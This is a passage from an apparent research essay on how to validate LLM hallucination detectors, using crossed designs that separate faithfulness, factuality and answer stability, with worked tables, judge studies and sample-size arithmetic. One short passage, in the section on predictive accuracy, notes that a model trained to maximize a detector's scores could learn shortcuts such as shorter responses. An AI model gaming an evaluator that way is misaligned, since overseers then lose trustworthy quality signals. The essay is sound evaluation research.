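A third version of the source could omit the year, so that it neither supports nor contradicts either answer. The two extra outputs would show whether a detector treats unsupported answers the same way as contradicted ones. Faithfulness and factuality would still be uncorrelated across all six outputs.

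A program that only checked whether the same year appeared in both texts would get perfect faithfulness scores on the first four outputs. For some facts, the altered source should therefore use the same words as the true one, but in an order that changes the meaning. For example, the true source could state that Alekhine beat Capablanca for the world chess title in 1927, and the altered one that Capablanca beat Alekhine.

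Some altered documents already exist. *HalluLens* (2025) describes FaithEval, a benchmark with contexts that contradict world knowledge, omit the answer or contradict each other. FaithEval tests whether language models answer from the context, and they often answer from common knowledge instead when the context is false. To test detectors on FaithEval, researchers would need to add answers that follow the context and answers that ignore it.

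Fadeeva and colleagues' altered passages come closer to a test of detectors. After the alterations, AlignScore's support scores were no longer related to truth, but semantic entropy's score on the same measure fell only from 0.53 to 0.45. However, the Llama model wrote new answers for the altered passages, so both the answers and the sources differed between conditions. Keeping the answers fixed would avoid this.

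### Making answer stability vary

The simplest way to vary stability is to use both famous and obscure subjects. The survey *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) cites evidence that models perform worse on less common facts, so their answers about obscure subjects should vary more. But a subject's popularity also affects a judge's knowledge of it, so researchers should measure stability directly by sampling each model's answers and having people check which answers mean the same thing. They should then draw new samples for the detectors. Otherwise, some questions will count as stable only because the first samples happened to agree.

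The study needs three kinds of question: ones the model reliably gets right, ones on which its answers vary, and ones it reliably gets wrong. Sorting questions only by whether the answers vary isn't enough, because SelfCheckGPT-NLI compares a particular answer with the samples. If every sample correctly gives 1889, SelfCheckGPT-NLI will pass 1889 and flag 1899, just as a factuality detector would. For questions the model reliably gets wrong, the false answer in the study should be the model's usual wrong answer. Popular misconceptions are a good source of such questions.

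Researchers also have to decide whether to give the model the source when it generates the samples. Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, measured how adding a document changed the uncertainty of Llama-2-chat's answers to PopQA questions. Their version of semantic entropy averaged 4.86 without a document, 4.37 with an irrelevant one and 3.19 with a relevant one. The average fell even when a retrieved document changed a correct answer to a wrong one, from 4.15 to 3.55.

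That last result is a failure if the score is meant to measure factuality, but it may be accurate as a measure of stability, because a document can make a model repeat a wrong answer more consistently. Irrelevant documents also have a more complicated effect than the averages show. Among the questions where the answer stayed the same, an irrelevant document raised semantic entropy from 3.90 to 4.32.

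Samples drawn without the source are the better main measure because they can't change when the source does. Comparing them with a second set drawn with the source would show how much the source stabilises the answers.

### Filling each cell

With the traits defined by evidence, as in the evidence design, two of the engines would give these six cells:

| Evidence (trait) | Three NLI models | Three judges from different developers |
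|---|---|---|
| Source document (faithfulness) | Does the source entail the answer? | Does the source support the answer? |
| Reliable evidence about the world (factuality) | Does the evidence entail the answer? | Is the answer true, given the evidence? |
| Samples from the same model (stability) | Do the samples contradict the answer? | Do the samples agree with the answer? |

This gives 18 scores for each output, or 27 if we add three measures of text similarity. The NLI models should be trained on different data. We should also check whether the judges make the same errors, since judges from different developers may not be independent. The stability row should also include semantic entropy, because the scores in the table depend on the particular answer as well as on the samples.

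Each detector should receive only the evidence assigned to its cell. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) varied what judges saw while keeping the judges and prompts the same. On a set of claims with source documents, three judges had balanced accuracies of 0.565 to 0.587 without the source and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. The choice of judge therefore mattered much less than access to the source, although the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

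Extra evidence can also make a judge less precise. When Kumar and colleagues put a correct reference summary beside a news article, the judge lost 82% of the precision it had gained from the article. Adding a factuality reference to a faithfulness prompt could similarly make the score less valid, even if the reference is entirely true.

A judge given the answer but not the source is a useful control. Its input is identical whether the answer is faithful or not, so any consistent difference between its scores in the two cases would reveal a mistake in the experiment.

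The answers should include close paraphrases as well as sentences that copy the source's wording. Kumar and colleagues found that a small entailment model matched a judge at finding errors in answers based on retrieved text (recall of 0.927 versus 0.915). On summaries, which paraphrase their sources, the entailment model's balanced accuracy was only 0.522. A study that used only copied wording could therefore conclude that entailment models and judges agree in general, when they agree only on easy text.

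### Predictions for each detector

Two differences in average risk score summarise how a detector behaves on the four outputs. The faithfulness effect is the average for unfaithful answers minus the average for faithful ones. The factuality effect is the average for false answers minus the average for true ones. The next table is a worked example with invented scores, assuming samples are drawn without the source.

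| Detector | True source, true answer | True source, false answer | Altered source, true answer | Altered source, false answer | Faithfulness effect | Factuality effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measures only faithfulness | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Measures only factuality | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Semantic entropy, stable question | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
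| Semantic entropy, unstable question | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| SelfCheckGPT-NLI, model reliably right | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.90 |
| SelfCheckGPT-NLI, model reliably wrong | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | −0.90 |
| Faithfulness judge swayed by its own knowledge | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

SelfCheckGPT-NLI looks like an excellent factuality detector on questions the model reliably gets right, but the effect of factuality on its scores reverses on questions the model reliably gets wrong.

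The judge in the last row mostly follows its instructions, but the truth of the answer also affects its score. Across the four outputs, its faithfulness scores correlate at 0.51 with those of the pure factuality detector, although faithfulness and factuality themselves are uncorrelated. In ordinary data, we couldn't tell whether a correlation like that came from the traits or from the judge.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest existing version of this experiment in *Judging Against the Reference*. They gave 13 judges a question, a short reference answer and a longer answer to grade. The reference and the graded answer could each be original or altered, which produces the same four pairings, with the reference as the source. The judges had to decide whether the answer matched the reference, even if the reference was wrong.

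Lee and colleagues report accuracy separately for original and altered references. If an "incorrect" verdict counts as a risk of 1, the faithfulness effect is the sum of the two accuracies minus 1, and the factuality effect is the accuracy with original references minus the accuracy with altered ones. The table shows both effects for science questions in which a random answer of the same type replaced the original reference.

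| Judge | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, altered reference | Faithfulness effect | Factuality effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 0.32 | 0.60 |

All five judges look nearly perfect when tested with only the original references. The altered references show that GPT-4o's verdicts depended as much on whether the answer was true as on whether it matched the reference, and that Llama-3.3-70B's depended more on whether it was true.

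Lee and colleagues conclude that greater capacity doesn't solve the problem. Their comparisons of model size support this, but the problem isn't universal, since GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 percentage points on any of the four datasets. Prompting isn't a reliable fix either, since asking GPT-4o to reason step by step increased its loss on these questions from 48.7 to 66.2 points.

The size of the effect also depends on how researchers alter the fact. GPT-4o's factuality effect on the science questions fell from 0.49 to 0.22 when the false answers were plausible instead of random. A study should use both kinds of false answer and report the results separately.

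Judges were also more likely to ignore an altered reference if it named a famous person. Popularity therefore affects more than just stability, and the predictions should allow for this.

Lee and colleagues found that when the altered reference was the judge's own wrong answer, the judge was about as accurate with it as with the original reference. They attribute this to the altered reference agreeing with the judge's beliefs. But the original reference contradicted those beliefs, so a judge that always relied on its own answer should have been less accurate with the original. Perhaps the judges had low confidence in these wrong answers. Recording each judge's confidence before it sees the reference would test this.

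Researchers should publish their predictions before running the detectors, and each prediction should include a numeric threshold for failure. For example, a prediction about a faithfulness detector might require a faithfulness effect of at least 0.50 and a factuality effect between −0.10 and 0.10. Kumar and colleagues recorded 37 predictions with 83 separately testable parts in advance, though only in a private repository. Of the 81 parts they tested, 50 went in the predicted direction but only 32 met their targets. Counting only direction would have made the theory behind the predictions look more successful than it was.

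### How many outputs

The standard error of a correlation r from n independent outputs is roughly

(1 − r²) / √(n − 1)

A correlation of 0.40 has a standard error of about 0.04 (0.84/√499) with 500 outputs and 0.21 (0.84/√16) with 17 systems, as in the matrix of summary ratings. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 0.32 to 0.47 with 500 outputs and from −0.10 to 0.74 with 17 systems.

Campbell and Fiske's criteria compare correlations, which takes more data. Suppose we want to distinguish a correlation of 0.40 from one of 0.30. If we treat the two estimates as independent, their difference has a standard error of about 0.055 with 500 outputs, so we could easily fail to detect a true difference of 0.10. We would need about 1,200 outputs for an 80% chance of detecting it. Both correlations come from the same outputs, so the exact number depends on how the scores are related.

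Five hundred facts in four pairings give 2,000 outputs, but the four outputs that share a fact aren't independent, because an unusual fact affects all of them. We should therefore calculate the faithfulness and factuality effects for each fact, then average each effect across facts. If the factuality effect has a standard deviation of 0.5 across facts, the standard error with 500 facts is 0.022. That is precise enough to detect an effect the size of GPT-4o's (0.49), but not one the size of GPT-5's (0.02).

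Outputs from one generator (the model that writes the answers) aren't independent either, because they share its style, knowledge and habits. As with judges that share errors, the effective number of independent outputs is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of outputs from each generator and ρ is how similar those outputs are in the quantity we want to estimate. If five generators each write 100 outputs and ρ is 0.05, the effective number is 500/5.95, or 84. The standard error of a correlation of 0.40 then rises from 0.04 to 0.09. More outputs from the same five generators would help only a little, since the effective number can never exceed 5/0.05, or 100.

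A multilevel model can account for both kinds of grouping:

score = pairing + fact + generator + generator × pairing + residual

The pairing term contains the faithfulness and factuality effects. The fact and generator terms allow some facts and generators to have higher scores overall, and the generator × pairing term allows those effects to differ between generators. If we care only about five particular generators, we can estimate a separate value for each. To generalise to other models, we would treat the generators as a sample from a larger population, and five would be too few for that.

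All the generators should answer the same questions, as in Valjakka and colleagues' study, so that different questions don't cause the differences between generators. To compute confidence intervals, we can resample facts, keeping each fact's outputs together, instead of resampling individual outputs.

### The causal objection

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, argue that a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. On this view, correlations can't settle whether a detector is valid, because shared method effects can also produce them. Fitting a factor model doesn't solve this problem, because the model starts from the same correlations.

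The crossed design partly answers the objection because researchers change faithfulness themselves. If a detector's score for an answer changes when only the source changes, the change in the source caused it. Borsboom and colleagues' second condition requires this kind of evidence.

But changing one property often changes another. Valjakka and colleagues removed elaborations from answers that a judge had graded with the faithfulness prompt. The share of factually correct answers that the judge flagged fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. Forty-five answers changed from flagged to passed and only 4 changed the other way, which is good evidence that the unsupported elaborations caused many of the flags. However, removing them also made the answers shorter, which could itself have reduced the flags. Replacing the elaborations with equally long text that the answer key supports would separate the two explanations.

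A detector's score should also stay the same when the relevant property doesn't change. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested both requirements on seven judges that assessed whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, which is close to faithfulness. Some edits strengthened a claim, for example by removing "may" or extending a result from one river basin to all basins. Others changed only the format, tone or word order. Three people checked whether each edit changed how much the sentence claimed.

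The researchers set each judge's threshold so that it kept its verdict on at least 90% of the harmless edits. On average, the judges kept their verdicts on 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed them on only 31.9% of the edits that strengthened a claim. Even the most sensitive judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, missed 44% of the strengthened claims. A judge that always gave the same verdict would score 100% on the harmless edits and 0% on the strengthened claims, so testing only harmless edits can give a useless judge a high score.

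The judges detected edits that broadened a claim more often (38.3%) than edits that made it more certain (26.2%). Before measuring this gap, Chen, Chen and colleagues had decided that anything below 0.10 would refute their prediction. The gap was 0.121, with a 95% interval of 0.052 to 0.189 from resampling whole base sentences. It is probably real, but it could still be below 0.10.

Their human checks also covered padding, such as "as is well known", which was meant to be harmless. In 67% of the first 46 padded sentences, at least two of the three annotators thought the padding changed how much the sentence claimed. After the researchers removed such phrases, the annotators still disagreed about whether extra descriptive detail had the same effect. Detector studies that use padding as a harmless edit also need people to check whether it changes how much a sentence claims.

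When a response is changed, a detector's verdict should move in the right direction. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Mistral-7B generated 493 pairs of responses, one meant to satisfy a rubric and one meant to violate it, and Qwen2.5-7B judged them. The judge distinguished them correctly in 37.7% of pairs, reversed them in 17.8%, and gave both the same verdict in 44.4%. Its rate of favourable verdicts was therefore only about 20 percentage points higher for the responses meant to satisfy the rubric. Both models are small, so stronger judges may do much better.

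Borsboom and colleagues' first condition is that the attribute exists, and experiments like these don't show that it does. This seems a minor problem for faithfulness, since a document either supports a claim or doesn't, apart from borderline cases. It is a bigger problem for "hallucination" as a single property, because an experimenter can't increase hallucination without deciding whether to make the answer less faithful, less true or both.

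Results from edited facts may also not generalise to the errors that models make naturally. A study should therefore include several hundred ordinary outputs from each generator, with separate human labels for faithfulness and factuality. Researchers could then use the edited outputs to test what affects each score and the ordinary outputs to measure how closely the scores agree in normal use.

### When predictive accuracy is enough

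For some uses, a developer doesn't need to know what a detector's score measures, as long as the detector catches the errors the developer wants to catch. Suppose a company has human reviewers check the 5% of its chatbot's answers that a detector scores as riskiest. If the company has reliable labels for a recent random sample of answers, it should use whichever detector puts the most errors in that 5%, even if that detector mainly measures answer length. It also needs to keep checking new samples.

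Predictive accuracy is less useful once conditions change. If the company tells its chatbot to give shorter answers, a detector that relies on length may stop working. A self-consistency detector may stop working when a new model makes fewer random errors and more consistent ones. Knowing what a detector measures helps predict these failures before new labels are available.

Training a model to get good scores from a detector is even riskier. Chen, Chen and colleagues found that choosing the shorter of two responses gives the right answer on 59.7% of the pairs in RewardBench, a benchmark for models that score responses. A scorer that learned this shortcut would do better than chance, but a language model trained to maximize its scores could just learn to write shorter responses.

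A detector's feedback can also make a system worse. In one of Kumar and colleagues' experiments, a model revised its responses after criticism from a judge that couldn't see the instructions. The share of requirements met fell from 84% to 70%, whereas simply telling the model to revise raised it to 87%. That judge would probably have done badly on an ordinary accuracy test too. But AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks outputs, so even a high score wouldn't show whether the detector's specific complaints were correct.

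Predictive accuracy also can't determine which labels to use. A detector with an AUROC of 0.90 against faithfulness labels and 0.60 against factuality labels may be excellent for checking summaries but poor for checking general knowledge. Someone still has to decide which property matters before choosing a detector by its AUROC.

### Reporting detectors that don't converge

If the detectors measure different properties, the clearest option is to report a separate score for each property and name it accordingly. For example, a report on a chatbot could state that 12% of its claims were unsupported by the source, 4% were false, and its answers to 20% of questions changed in meaning when the questions were asked again. The report should also name the evidence and the engine behind each score. A single "hallucination rate" wouldn't show whether a change to the chatbot had made it more truthful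 or only more consistent.

If detectors of the same property disagree, researchers should do more than rename the scores. They should report each detector's faithfulness and factuality effects, and leave any detector that doesn't behave as predicted out of the average, because averaging a valid detector with an invalid one can give a worse result than the valid detector alone.

A composite makes sense if it has a stated purpose and a reason for combining its parts in a particular way. Fadeeva and colleagues' FRANQ, for example, estimates whether a claim is true:

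P(true) = P(faithful) × P(true if faithful) + P(unfaithful) × P(true if unfaithful)

Suppose a claim has a 0.9 probability of being faithful, a 0.95 probability of being true if it is faithful, and a 0.4 probability of being true if it isn't. Its estimated probability of being true is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.895. This composite score uses faithfulness but doesn't equate it with truth, so a true claim that the source doesn't mention can still get a high score.

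FRANQ estimates the first probability with AlignScore and the other two with scores based on the model's uncertainty, which it calibrates on labelled answers. It outperformed its separate components in most of Fadeeva and colleagues' short-answer tests. With the altered passages, it scored 0.48, compared with 0.45 for semantic entropy and −0.03 for AlignScore.

Publishing the component scores along with the composite lets readers check what a change in the composite means. *Constructed measures and causal inference* argues that the reality behind a constructed score usually has several parts with different causal effects, and that factor analysis can't adequately test whether there is only one part. For example, two chatbots with the same FRANQ score might need different fixes if one misreads accurate passages and the other faithfully repeats false ones.

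FRANQ's result with altered passages also depended on knowing that the passages contained errors. Fadeeva and colleagues changed how they estimated whether faithful claims were true, replacing semantic entropy with the probability the model assigned to its answer when it wasn't shown the passages. A developer who didn't know about the errors would have had no reason to make that change.
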